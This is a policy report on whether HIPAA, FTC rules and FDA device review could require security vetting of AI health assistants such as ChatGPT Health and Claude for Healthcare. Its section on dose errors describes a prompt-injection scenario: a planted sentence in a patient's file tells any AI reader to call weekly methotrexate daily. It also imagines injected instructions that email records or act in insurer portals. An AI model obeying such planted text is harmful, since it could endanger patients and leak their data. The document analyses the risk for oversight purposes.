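# Can HIPAA and FDA device review be extended to security vetting of general-purpose AI health assistants?

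## General-purpose AI health assistants and what security vetting means

A general-purpose AI health assistant is a chatbot that runs on a model made for any task and that people use for health questions or patient care. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two American examples. In 2026 both companies began letting people connect their medical records to these chatbots, and they sold versions to hospitals.

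Two bodies of US law seem like a natural basis for vetting the security of such products. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information held by doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and some software counts as a device. Neither HIPAA nor the device rules were written with chatbots in mind. Whether they can cover a product that answers both tax and chemotherapy questions depends a good deal on how the product reaches patients and what data it can read.

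### One model, four routes to a patient

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains for many uses and then builds products on. It takes in and produces text, images or sound. On its own, it holds no one's medical chart and cannot send an email. The software around it provides standing instructions, access to files and other programs, and limits on what it may do without a person's approval.

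The same model can therefore be used in very different settings. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 models powered all of OpenAI's products for healthcare organisations, including the API that outside developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise offers Claude to hospitals, insurers, startups and individual subscribers. A weakness in a model affects every product that uses it, but the harm it can do depends on what the surrounding software lets the model read and act on.

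Four cases cover the ground.

| Case | What it is | What the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | A health question in a normal chatbot | What the user types or uploads |
| Consumer assistant | A chatbot linked to the user's own records | The chat, plus those records |
| Hospital assistant | The same model, sold to a hospital for its staff | Patient records that the hospital opens to it |
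| Built-on device | A narrow medical product that runs on the model | Whatever the product's maker sends it |

Ordinary chat is almost certainly the largest category of use. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that healthcare made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide, with over 40 million people asking about it every day. That month, OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week asking health and wellness questions, and by July it counted more than 300 million. These are the company's own figures, and "wellness" is a broad term. The counts include people who haven't connected anything or signed up for a medical product.

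OpenAI launched its consumer assistant, ChatGPT Health, as a pilot on 7 January 2026, with a waitlist and a small group of early users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space inside the app with its own files, its own memory and extra encryption. This space could use context from other chats, but health information could not leave it. Medical records arrived through b.well, a company that connects to the record systems of US healthcare providers. According to b.well (2026), the user authorises the connection from inside ChatGPT. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*, a vendor's blog post on the later launch, also lists Google's health AI work and Perplexity Health as b.well customers. A break-in at b.well could therefore affect users of several assistants at once, and a security check of the chatbot alone would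 miss it.

OpenAI launched the product to US adults on 23 July, on free and paid plans, and removed the separation between the protected health space and other chats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that it did so because, among people with access to the pilot, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the health space. This figure is a share of conversations, not of people, and covers only the pilot group. OpenAI does not give the size of that group or say how it decided which conversations were health-related, though its example, a food allergy that comes up while someone plans meals, suggests a broad definition.

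OpenAI now lets ChatGPT draw on connected health records in any conversation, if the user permits it, rather than trying harder to steer users into the separate health space. This is convenient, but it gives up an isolation that the company had presented in January as a protection. It also blurs the table's distinction between ordinary chat and the consumer assistant, because a conversation about dinner can move from the first category to the second when the model consults the records.

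At the July launch, ChatGPT asked permission by default before it used connected records. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists the default as "Allow low-risk actions", which is looser than the "Always ask" setting. The feature is now also available on Android and in the desktop app. OpenAI says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and does not offer a business associate agreement for it. HIPAA requires this contract when an outside company handles patient information for a hospital or insurer.

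Anthropic entered the same market four days after OpenAI's pilot, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026). US subscribers on two of its paid plans can link lab results and health records to Claude through HealthEx, a startup, or Function, a lab-testing service. Anthropic announced these consumer connections alongside its tools for hospitals and insurers, and credited both to improvements in Claude's general intelligence.

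The leading example of a hospital assistant is ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI released on 8 January 2026. It was already rolling out at Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai, the HCA Healthcare chain and others. A hospital gets a managed workspace with access controls and audit logs, a business associate agreement, and a promise that OpenAI will not train models on its content. Since 1 September hospitals have been able to connect it to Epic, a widely used electronic record system, so that a doctor can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit. In November OpenAI added agents that operate other software by clicking and typing. *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which the work starts with a patient's message and ends with an authorisation request for an MRI scan. Anthropic suggests similar jobs for its counterpart, Claude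 for Healthcare, such as sorting patients' messages to their care team.

The example of a built-on device here is hypothetical. Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI use OpenAI's API for tasks such as writing up visits and booking appointments, but OpenAI presents these products as documentation and scheduling tools, not as medical devices. Anthropic comes closer when it invites startups to build tools that support clinical decisions. Suppose a small company sells clinics a program that only recommends drug doses for arthritis patients. The program sends the patient's details to a foundation model and shows the doctor the dose it returns, but the clinic may never learn whose model it is.

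### Three ways to get a dose wrong

One of those arthritis patients, for example, takes methotrexate. Doctors prescribe it for arthritis as a single weekly dose, and taking it every day can kill a patient. She has linked her records to a chatbot and asks it how often to take her tablets.

If the model misreads the chart and answers "daily" without anyone having attacked it, that is a *safety* failure. The records can cause the same kind of failure. For example, OpenAI warns users that a drug may stay on their list after they have stopped taking it.

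Now suppose the model reads charts correctly, but someone has added a sentence to a letter in her file telling any AI that reads it to describe the dose as daily, and the model does so. This is a *security* failure because someone caused it deliberately by exploiting a weakness. In this technique, called prompt injection, text planted in what a model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes in one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

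Or the chatbot gives the right answer, but an advertiser learns that she takes methotrexate. This is a *privacy* failure. It doesn't affect her treatment, and it can happen without an attacker or a mistake if a company decides to share the information.

These categories overlap somewhat. A planted sentence could tell the model to email the file to a stranger, which would be a security failure with a privacy harm. OpenAI evidently anticipates something like this. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another connected service that could disclose health information, extra safeguards check that the sharing matches what the user asked for. The risk also grows along the four routes. In ordinary chat, planted text has to arrive in something the user pastes or uploads or that the chatbot finds online, and there is no linked chart for it to corrupt or steal. A hospital assistant that sorts patient messages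 constantly reads text from outsiders. If it can also click and type, it could carry a planted instruction straight into an insurer's portal, unless the hospital requires a person to approve each step, which OpenAI lets hospitals configure.

It matters which of the three a piece of evidence is about. When OpenAI connected its hospital assistant to patient records, it had physicians evaluate the responses. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they rated 99.1% of the responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. That is a good result for safety, as the developer measured it. The uses it names are ordinary clinical work, such as medication review and handoff summaries. A model could score 99.1% on this evaluation and still respond badly to a hostile letter in the chart.

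Much of the evidence on privacy consists of promises. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, an advocacy group unrelated to the Epic record system), objected in January that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) includes her remarks. Her first point is too strong, since OpenAI itself acknowledges that some of the data may fall under consumer health privacy laws in Washington state and Nevada. Her second point has held up rather well. In July OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. By 19 November, OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) allowed it to use conversations that refer to those records to improve its models, depending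 on the user's settings. The synced records themselves still cannot be used for training or ad targeting, and OpenAI says it does not sell personal data. In July OpenAI had also promised not to use the conversations for ad targeting, but the November notice does not repeat that promise.

### Four tests for security vetting

Companies use "security review" for anything from a questionnaire to a month of simulated attacks. Security vetting, in the sense that matters for a public safeguard, is narrower. It is a security check that passes four tests:

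- It is mandatory. The law requires it, so a developer cannot skip it when a launch date slips.
- It happens before release, while patients are not yet exposed.
- Someone other than the developer judges the result.
- The judge has the power to refuse, and a product that fails stays off the market until its maker fixes it.

OpenAI's testing of the consumer assistant meets the timing criterion for vetting but not the others. Physicians tried the product extensively before the July launch, and the company runs red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, aimed at connected health information. There is no reason to think this work is poor. But the testing is voluntary, OpenAI judges the results itself, and no one else could have decided against the launch.

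The closest thing to vetting in OpenAI's account is a check it imposed on other companies. In the January pilot, any outside app had to meet OpenAI's privacy and security requirements and go through an additional security review before it could appear in ChatGPT Health. For app makers, this meant that an outside party reviewed the app before release and could refuse it. The check fell short of vetting only because no law required it, so OpenAI could have dropped it at any time. OpenAI does not describe any outside party that reviews its own model in this way.

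Hospitals have some leverage as buyers because they can refuse to sign a contract. But a hospital's refusal protects only its own patients, and the contract mostly allocates responsibility. Anthropic lists the Claude features that its business associate agreement covers, and cautions that "covered" means only that the agreement applies. One covered feature is a mode that lets Claude's programming tool act with fewer approvals from the user. Connectors, which link Claude to other companies' services, are not covered. The automatic security scan of add-ons is unavailable in the HIPAA configuration of the programming tool and of Anthropic's desktop agent, so Anthropic tells customers to review each add-on themselves.

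The timing test is hard to apply because an assistant can change substantially after release. Between January and November 2026, OpenAI gave its consumer assistant new underlying models, removed its wall, loosened its default permissions and extended it to more kinds of device. An examiner who approved the January version would not have examined the product in use by November. A vetting scheme has to define which changes count as a new release, or it will inspect each product once and miss later versions.

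It also needs someone to run it, and four federal bodies already hold pieces of the job:

- The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the cabinet department that writes the HIPAA rules.
- Its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces them.
- The FDA, also part of HHS, regulates medical devices and can keep some of them off the market.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sits outside HHS, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, broken privacy promises among them.

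## Whom HIPAA binds and what security it requires

HIPAA binds certain organisations and protects medical information only while one of them, or a contractor working for one, holds it. A company that sells a chatbot to hospitals therefore takes on federal security duties that it would not have if it sold the same chatbot directly to patients.

### Three definitions

HIPAA's scope depends on three terms defined in *§ 160.103 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. A *covered entity* is a health plan, a health care clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data from one format to another), or a health care provider who sends health information electronically in certain standard transactions. Most of these transactions involve insurance, such as claims, payments and eligibility checks. A doctor who takes only cash and never deals electronically with an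 insurer can fall outside HIPAA.

A chatbot developer could arguably be a health care provider under HIPAA without being a covered entity. The regulation defines a provider as anyone who furnishes health care, or is paid for it, in the normal course of business, and its definition of health care includes "counseling" and "assessment" concerning a person's condition. A company that sells subscriptions to a chatbot that interprets blood tests might therefore be a provider. But a provider that conducts none of the standard transactions, such as filing insurance claims, is not a covered entity, and a company that charges users a monthly fee has no reason to file claims. It would become a covered entity if it began to bill insurers for its chatbot's advice.

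A *business associate* is an outside person or company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on behalf of a covered entity. Billing firms and cloud hosts are common examples. Subcontractors and anyone who offers a personal health record to individuals on behalf of a covered entity also count. A company becomes a business associate by doing this work, whether or not it has signed the contract that HIPAA requires.

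*Protected health information* is individually identifiable health information, with a few exclusions such as school records and the files a hospital keeps on its own employees. The information must concern a person's health, care or payment for care, and must identify that person or give a reasonable basis for doing so. A provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse must also have created or received it.

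Read literally, this last definition depends on where information came from, so a hospital's blood test still meets it after a copy reaches a chatbot company's servers. A neighbouring provision, eCFR's *§ 160.102 Applicability*, ends the protection by applying the rules only to covered entities and, where the rules so provide, to business associates. In commentary reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS acknowledged that many other organisations use identifiable health information, but wrote that its "jurisdiction under the statute is limited" to the three listed kinds of covered entity. In practice, then, protected health information means identifiable health information held by a covered entity or a business associate.

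If a user tells a chatbot about mouth ulcers she has never mentioned to a doctor, no provider has created or received that information. It therefore falls outside HIPAA's definition of protected health information and also fails the applicability test.

### One lab result on its way to a chatbot

The arthritis patient who takes methotrexate needs regular blood tests because the drug can damage the liver. Her hospital's laboratory measures her liver enzymes and files the result in her electronic record. The hospital bills her insurer electronically, so it is a covered entity. The company that supplies its record system is a business associate. Everyone who has handled the result so far must protect it under HIPAA.

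The patient has a legal right to a copy of the result and can tell the hospital to send it to an app she chooses. In ChatGPT, she searches for her hospital, signs in to its patient portal and consents to the connection. The request goes through b.well, the company that links OpenAI to hospital record systems, and the hospital's system releases the result.

HIPAA stops applying at this step. According to HHS guidance on health apps, HIPAA does not protect information that an app has received at the patient's direction, unless the app is itself a covered entity or a business associate. The hospital has no HIPAA liability if such an app later suffers a breach. Because b.well makes this connection for the patient and not for the hospital, the protection has probably ended by the time the liver result reaches b.well, before OpenAI receives it. HIPAA's security requirements still apply to the hospital's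 own copy.

A hospital that distrusts the app can do little. According to the same guidance, it may not refuse to send the data because the app will share it for research or does not encrypt what it stores. The patient may even ask the hospital to send the result unencrypted. The hospital is then not responsible if someone intercepts it on the way, although HHS suggests that it may want to warn her the first time. HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, a page on a compliance website, says a hospital may, as an exception, turn away an app that would endanger the hospital's own systems. This allows a limited security check, but the check does not protect records after they leave the hospital.

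Patients had a right to copies of their health records, but not many records moved while getting a copy was slow and awkward. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made access easier in two ways, according to *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Act penalises "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to, or exchange or use of, electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it. It also requires healthcare organisations to maintain standardised APIs, so that an app can request records from many hospitals in the same way. By February 2026 people had filed more than 1,600 complaints through the government's information-blocking portal.

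HHS has since made it cheaper and faster for patients to move their records outside HIPAA's protection. In November 2026 it finalised changes to the Privacy Rule, the part of HIPAA that governs who may use and see health information. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the new version gives hospitals 15 days to answer a patient's request for records and makes transfers to personal health apps free. The old limit was 30 days. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investment newsletter. The 15-day limit matters more to patients whose clinics have no connection to ChatGPT than to those whose portals sync with it in a few minutes.

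HHS also finalised a rule in October that eases its certification requirements for health record software. It postponed its proposed changes to the information-blocking rules (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), so the existing duty to release records remains in place for now.

### The four cases

| Case | Whom HIPAA binds | Does HIPAA bind the model's developer? |
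|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Nobody, if the user is a patient | No |
| Consumer assistant | The hospital, for its own copy of the record | No |
| Hospital assistant | The hospital and the developer | Yes, as a business associate |
| Built-on device | The clinic, the device's maker and usually the developer | Yes, if it receives identifiable patient data |

The first row changes if the user is a doctor. A doctor who pastes a named patient's notes into a consumer chatbot very likely violates HIPAA, because this gives protected health information to a company that has not signed a business associate agreement. OpenAI directs doctors to either ChatGPT for Healthcare or ChatGPT for Clinicians.

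The second and third rows can involve the same model, the same patient and the same liver result. When her rheumatologist asks the hospital's assistant what has changed since the last visit, OpenAI processes the result on behalf of the hospital, which makes it a business associate. When the patient asks the same question at home, OpenAI is working for her. She is not a covered entity, so OpenAI cannot be her business associate. The consumer tools are not under HIPAA, but MedCity News (2026) took up the distinction because people kept asking whether they were, given that leading hospitals use the same companies' products.

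HIPAA could apply to the developer of the consumer assistant without any change to the software if a hospital offered the assistant to its patients as the hospital's own service. The developer would then be a business associate, because the definition expressly includes providing a personal health record on behalf of a covered entity. However, OpenAI's *HIPAA Guide*, which covers some of its business services but not ChatGPT for Healthcare, forbids customers to create accounts directly on those services for patients, health plan members or their families.

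The chain is longer for the built-on device, the hypothetical program that recommends arthritis drug doses. The clinic is a covered entity, and the small company that makes the program is its business associate. The model's developer also becomes a business associate, as a subcontractor, if the program sends it identifiable details. If the small company instead properly removes everything that could identify the patient and sends only her age band, diagnosis and kidney function, the developer receives no protected health information. HIPAA then does not bind the developer, even though a flaw in its model could still produce the wrong dose. If the company sold the same program directly to patients, HIPAA would bind no one in the chain.

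### OpenAI, its critics and the right to move a record

Nate Gross, OpenAI's head of health, told reporters in January 2026 that for consumer products "HIPAA doesn't apply in this setting" (The Verge, quoted in Medical Economics, 2026). Outside lawyers agree. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* concludes that OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate for ChatGPT Health. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reaches the same conclusion for ChatGPT's health feature and similar products sold directly to consumers.

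The critics do not dispute this reading, but they object to its consequences. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the United States has no general-purpose privacy law to cover what HIPAA does not. He argued in CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules* that each company therefore sets its own rules for the health data it holds, and that weak rules could put sensitive information in real danger. Sara Geoghegan of EPIC gave the example of 23andMe, the genetic testing company that went bankrupt and was sold in 2025. Data from customers who had trusted the company's promises passed to a new owner.

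In January, EPIC's Geoghegan also warned that people who share their records with ChatGPT would remove HIPAA's protection from those records. More precisely, the original records stay protected, but the copy given to ChatGPT does not have that protection. The loss is still serious because a thief needs only one copy. *Beyond HIPAA* (2026), by Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues, proposes a law limiting the health data companies may collect and keep to what the service needs. This would leave less for an attacker to steal, but it would not stop planted text from changing a dose, since the assistant needs the medication list to answer at all.

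The reply to the critics is that patients are entitled to move their own data. *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions*, from b.well, a company that makes money from such transfers, makes a version of this argument. It contends that many consumer privacy rights apply where HIPAA does not, and that control depends on what users experience as well as on what the law provides. It holds that before connecting anything, users should see which data an app will access, who can view it and for how long. A broader argument, independent of b.well's interests, is that hospitals have often made records hard to obtain and could do so again if they could veto their patients' software. The Future of Privacy Forum accepts that patients now decide where their records go, but adds that they may decide without knowing which protections apply.

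A patient's right to move a record is a good argument against letting hospitals block transfers, but a much weaker one against imposing security duties on the company that receives the record. Similarly, American banks must satisfy their examiners even though customers are free to choose their own bank.

The way companies use HIPAA's name causes some of the confusion. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic describes Claude for Healthcare as "built on HIPAA-ready infrastructure" and that OpenAI's healthcare products "support" HIPAA compliance. Both phrases describe products sold to healthcare organisations, where the law does apply, so readers can infer little from them about the consumer versions. In the same article, Geoghegan warns that many companies call themselves HIPAA compliant when they mean that HIPAA places no obligations on them.

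### What applies outside HIPAA

Most of the regulation of consumer assistants comes from three laws, all named in the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the rules for consumer health AI.

The oldest of these laws is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises extra encryption for health records and does not provide it, the FTC can sue for deception. The agency has also long considered it deceptive or unfair for a company to apply weaker privacy terms, without consent, to data it collected under stronger ones. This somewhat limits OpenAI's freedom to rewrite its promises, including the July promise about training that it loosened in November. The notice in which OpenAI made that change does not distinguish between earlier and later conversations.

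The FTC can also treat poor security as an unfair practice in itself, but its power to set security standards this way is uncertain. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to adopt a reasonable security programme. The court held that the order was too vague to enforce because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing.

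The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers personal health records outside HIPAA. Roughly, such a record is an electronic file of someone's health information that can draw on several sources and is managed mainly for that person. The consumer assistant seems to fit, since it can combine hospital records with data from Apple Health and a lab-testing service. It is less clear whether ordinary chat does. After a breach, the company must notify the affected users, the FTC and, for large breaches, the news media. Since 2024 the rule has expressly counted a disclosure that the user did not authorise as a breach, even without a break-in. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had shared users' health information with advertising platforms. GoodRx paid $1.5 million.

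Washington state's My Health My Data Act comes closest to a security law for chatbots. It covers information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future health, whether or not a doctor was involved, so it can cover ordinary chat as well as linked records. Companies need consent to collect more of this data than their service requires. They must also maintain administrative, technical and physical security practices that meet the reasonable standard of care in their industry. The state attorney general and consumers who suffer harm can sue. The Act does not cover protected health information that HIPAA governs.

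California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act treats some businesses that offer software for managing medical information as healthcare providers. HIPAA has no similar provision.

None of these laws requires a security check before release. The FTC Act applies after a company has broken a promise or exposed people to harm, and the breach rule applies only after data has leaked. Washington requires consent before a company collects certain data, but consent does not show whether the product is secure. "Reasonable care in the industry" is also a weak standard for such a young industry, because a court would have only a few other chatbot companies' practices to compare against.

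The FTC sometimes requires an independent assessment of a company's security, typically every two years, as part of a settlement. The agency therefore has experience with outside assessors, but it requires them only after a company has gotten into trouble. b.well has gone beyond what the law requires. According to CyberScoop, it follows a voluntary industry code that makes it answerable to the FTC, and it aims to meet or exceed HIPAA's standards through measures that include private security certifications. Those certifications cover b.well's systems and provide no evidence about how the connected AI model handles a hostile document.

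### What the Security Rule requires

HIPAA requires the organizations it covers to have "reasonable and appropriate administrative, physical, and technical safeguards", as quoted by CyberScoop, and the Security Rule specifies these for electronic protected health information. A 2009 law extended the rule to business associates, so it applies directly to OpenAI when OpenAI processes a hospital's records.

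Administrative safeguards require an organisation to name someone responsible for security, train its staff, decide who may see which information, and plan for emergencies. Physical safeguards cover buildings, workstations and the disposal of old drives. Technical safeguards include unique user names, logs of who opened which record, and protection for data in transit.

Some of the detailed measures are required and others are "addressable". For example, every user must have a unique identifier, but encryption of stored records is addressable, so an organisation must consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If the organisation decides that it is not, it must record why and use an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists. Addressable measures are not optional, although the word has misled people into treating them that way. Still, a hospital can lawfully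 leave some data unencrypted if it has a good enough reason on file. HHS had to draft one rule for both a national hospital chain and a dentist with two employees.

The choice among measures depends on the risk analysis. Each covered entity and business associate must accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic health information it holds. It must then reduce those risks to a reasonable level and re-evaluate its security periodically as its operations change. The rule does not prescribe a method or a passing score. Its general wording covers a system that reads patient charts, although it does not mention language models.

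How well the rule covers prompt injection depends on what the attacker wants. If a planted sentence makes the hospital's assistant email a patient's file to a stranger, confidentiality has failed, and a competent risk analysis should have considered that possibility. The rule covers the methotrexate attack less easily. An outsider sends the hospital a letter, a clerk files it as usual, and the assistant reads it and gives the wrong dose. No information has been stolen, and the medication list in the chart is still correct. The rule defines integrity as information not having been altered or destroyed without authorisation. One could argue that the assistant's false answer is corrupted health information, but regulators wrote the rule with tampered databases in mind. HIPAA protects records, so it only indirectly protects a patient whose treatment depends on how an assistant reads them.

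Before a hospital lets a vendor handle patient data, it must obtain a business associate agreement giving satisfactory assurances that the vendor will protect the data. In the agreement, the vendor promises to follow the Security Rule, report security incidents and bind its subcontractors to the same obligations. The hospital does not have to inspect the vendor's systems or monitor its work. But McDonald Hopkins' *Who is a HIPAA business associate?* explains that the hospital can be liable for a business associate that legally counts as its agent, which gives it a financial reason to care about the vendor's security.

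The government checks compliance after an organisation has begun handling data. OCR, the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, investigates complaints and reported breaches and occasionally audits organisations. It can impose fines or negotiate a settlement that includes a plan of corrections. The maximum fine for repeated violations of a single provision is roughly $2 million a year, which would be a far greater burden for a small clinic than for a leading AI developer. Patients whose data leaks do not yet receive a share of the money. A 2009 law required HHS to write rules within three years for giving them one, and according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS now plans to propose such rules in November 2027.

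HHS does not certify anyone as HIPAA compliant or recognise certificates that private companies sell. A hospital therefore cannot check an official list to see whether a chatbot vendor meets the Security Rule.

### The proposed revision

In January 2025 HHS published a proposal to make the Security Rule much more specific. It would largely remove the distinction between required and addressable measures. Organisations would have to encrypt patient data, with limited exceptions, and use multi-factor login, in which a password alone is not enough. They would need a written inventory of the technology that handles patient data and a map of how the data moves through their networks, both updated at least once a year. They would also have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months and have qualified people try to break into their systems every twelve months.

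The change that matters most for a hospital assistant would require the hospital to obtain written verification, at least once a year, that each business associate, such as the assistant's vendor, has put the required technical safeguards in place. Someone with cybersecurity expertise would have to analyse the vendor's systems, and someone with authority at the vendor would have to certify the result. This is considerably stronger than a contractual promise. But the expert could be the vendor's own employee, and the verification would cover controls such as encryption and login, so a vendor could pass even if its model still followed planted instructions.

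The proposed security revision is not law, although some compliance websites write as though it were final. The mistake is easier to make because HHS did finalise a major HIPAA rule in November 2026, but that one changed the Privacy Rule. HHS had planned to finish the security revision in May 2026. *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from the EHR Association, the trade group for makers of health record software, explains that HHS has moved the revision from its current agenda to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. If the dates hold, hospitals will have to start complying with the Privacy Rule's faster requirements for releasing records that same month.

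Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only part of the proposal, probably the less controversial measures that reduce risk most. This is a guess, and the firm wrongly predicted in the same note that HHS would leave the 15-day deadline out of the Privacy Rule. HHS estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year, which is one reason to expect cuts.

The record-software industry has a more technical objection. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) says the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow the recommendations of a "current authoritative source", without naming any standard or source. Such vague wording keeps a rule from going out of date but leaves companies unsure whether they comply. The problem is manageable for encryption because the government already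 publishes widely accepted standards. A similar clause on prompt injection would be harder to follow because far fewer accepted standards exist.

### HIPAA on the four tests

HIPAA meets the first test of security vetting for the hospital assistant because it requires both the hospital and the developer to analyse their risks, even when a launch date is close.

The Security Rule fails the second test because OpenAI can release a new version to every hospital in the country without showing it to anyone first, although each hospital should complete its own analysis before giving the assistant access to patient records. The third test requires a judge other than the developer, but under the rule each organisation assesses itself. OCR may review that assessment after a breach or a complaint, possibly years later. On the fourth test, OCR can punish a violation and demand changes, but the assistant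 doesn't need its approval. The proposed revision would strengthen the security work but leave the results on these three tests largely unchanged.

The Security Rule does not bind the developer of the consumer assistant or ordinary chat, so neither reaches the first test. The built-on device scores like the hospital assistant if its maker sells to clinics, and like the consumer assistant if its maker sells to patients.

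### Can hospitals serve as the gate?

One could object that this scoring should treat the hospital as the gatekeeper. The hospital is independent of the developer, must analyse the risk before it exposes patient data, and can decline to buy. If enough hospitals insist on good security, a developer that wants their business will have to provide it. The objection has some merit, because a hospital chain with dozens of sites can ask for test results that no individual user could obtain, and it can switch off features it considers too risky. A hospital also knows things that a federal examiner would not, such as which staff will use the assistant and which records it can open.

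The hospital does not know how the model behaves under attack unless the developer tells it or lets it test the model. A thorough test needs specialists, time and preferably deeper access than a customer gets. Few hospitals have the specialists, and HIPAA does not oblige a developer to grant the access. OpenAI's *HIPAA Guide* makes customers responsible for evaluating their own use of the services it covers, and describes its recommendations as minimum configurations that are not exhaustive. This division of legal responsibility is fairly ordinary, but it means that the hospital, which has the least information about the model, must make the final judgement on whether the model is safe to connect.

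The product can also change after a hospital has assessed it. OpenAI announced its computer-use agents on 16 November in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. A hospital that finished its risk analysis in October had examined an assistant that could read charts. If the hospital then turned on the agents, the assistant could also carry out a planted instruction in other software. The Security Rule calls for a new evaluation after such a change, but it does not require anyone to check that the evaluation took place before a clerk started using the new feature.

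If a hospital finds a serious weakness in a model and rejects it, HIPAA does not require the hospital to warn others, which may still sign contracts to use the model. Hundreds of hospitals could each pay for a similar review of the same model or, more likely, each assume that larger hospitals had reviewed it properly. Hospitals could voluntarily organise a shared assessment, which would solve much of this problem, but it would not be mandatory.

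Hospitals can screen only the software they buy. A hospital's security team can reject a chatbot for staff use, but if a patient asks the hospital to send her records to that chatbot, the hospital must send them, even if it knows that the company does not encrypt them.

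## When software counts as a medical device

The FDA can keep some products off the market until it has examined them, a power that neither OCR nor a hospital has over a chatbot. For software, this power covers only medical devices. Whether a program is a device depends mainly on the use its maker intends, and much less on how it works or how much harm it could do.

### The definition and its components

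Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or "other similar or related article" that meets certain conditions. Its maker must intend it to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. Articles that appear in two official compendia also count, though this rarely matters for software. An article that achieves its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, such as a pill, is not a device.

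Software is not in the list, but the definition ends by excluding certain "software functions". Congress would not have needed that exclusion if software could never be a device. The FDA drafted a general software policy in 1989 and withdrew it in 2005 because products had become too varied and complex for it. The agency now uses several narrower guidances instead, including *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which recounts this history.

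The definition also includes "any component, part, or accessory". This matters for the built-on device, because the foundation model behind the arthritis program looks very much like a component. The grammar can be read broadly, so that anything that goes into a device is itself a device. On a narrower reading, a component counts only if its own maker intends it for a medical purpose, since the words about intended use apply to every article on the list. A developer that sells one model to both tax advisers and clinics would prefer the narrower reading. The FDA rarely has to settle the question, because it holds the maker of the finished device responsible for what goes into it.

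### How the FDA decides what a maker intends

A wooden stick is a medical device when sold to doctors as a tongue depressor but not when sold to an ice-cream factory, because its intended use is different. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. "Objective" means that the FDA judges intent from evidence and does not have to accept the maker's own account of it.

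Evidence of a product's intended use can include what the maker says in labels, advertisements or conversation, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it. The FDA added the words on design in 2021 and described them as its longstanding policy, according to the preamble quoted in Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021). A disclaimer that an app is for entertainment is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone if the app has input fields for kidney function and current methotrexate dose.

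If a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it has never advertised, the FDA may also treat that knowledge as evidence that the company intends that use. The rule makes one exception, for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. The agency will not infer a new intended use for such a device solely because the company knows that health care providers use it "off-label". By its wording, the exception does not cover products that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted, or use by patients. Both gaps bear on whether a general-purpose chatbot has a medical intended use.

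Intended use can also change as a product passes from one company to another. A seller that intends a product for different uses than its supplier did must label it for those uses. A startup that sells a general-purpose model to clinics as a dose recommender has therefore given its own product a medical purpose, regardless of what the model's developer intended.

### General-purpose articles

Hospitals also buy many products that people don't think of as medical devices, such as glassware and ordinary computers. The eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* (21 CFR 807.65(c)) comes closest to addressing them. It exempts makers of "general purpose articles such as chemical reagents or laboratory equipment" from registering with the FDA, but only if people trained in using the articles generally know what they are for and the maker does not label or promote them for medical uses.

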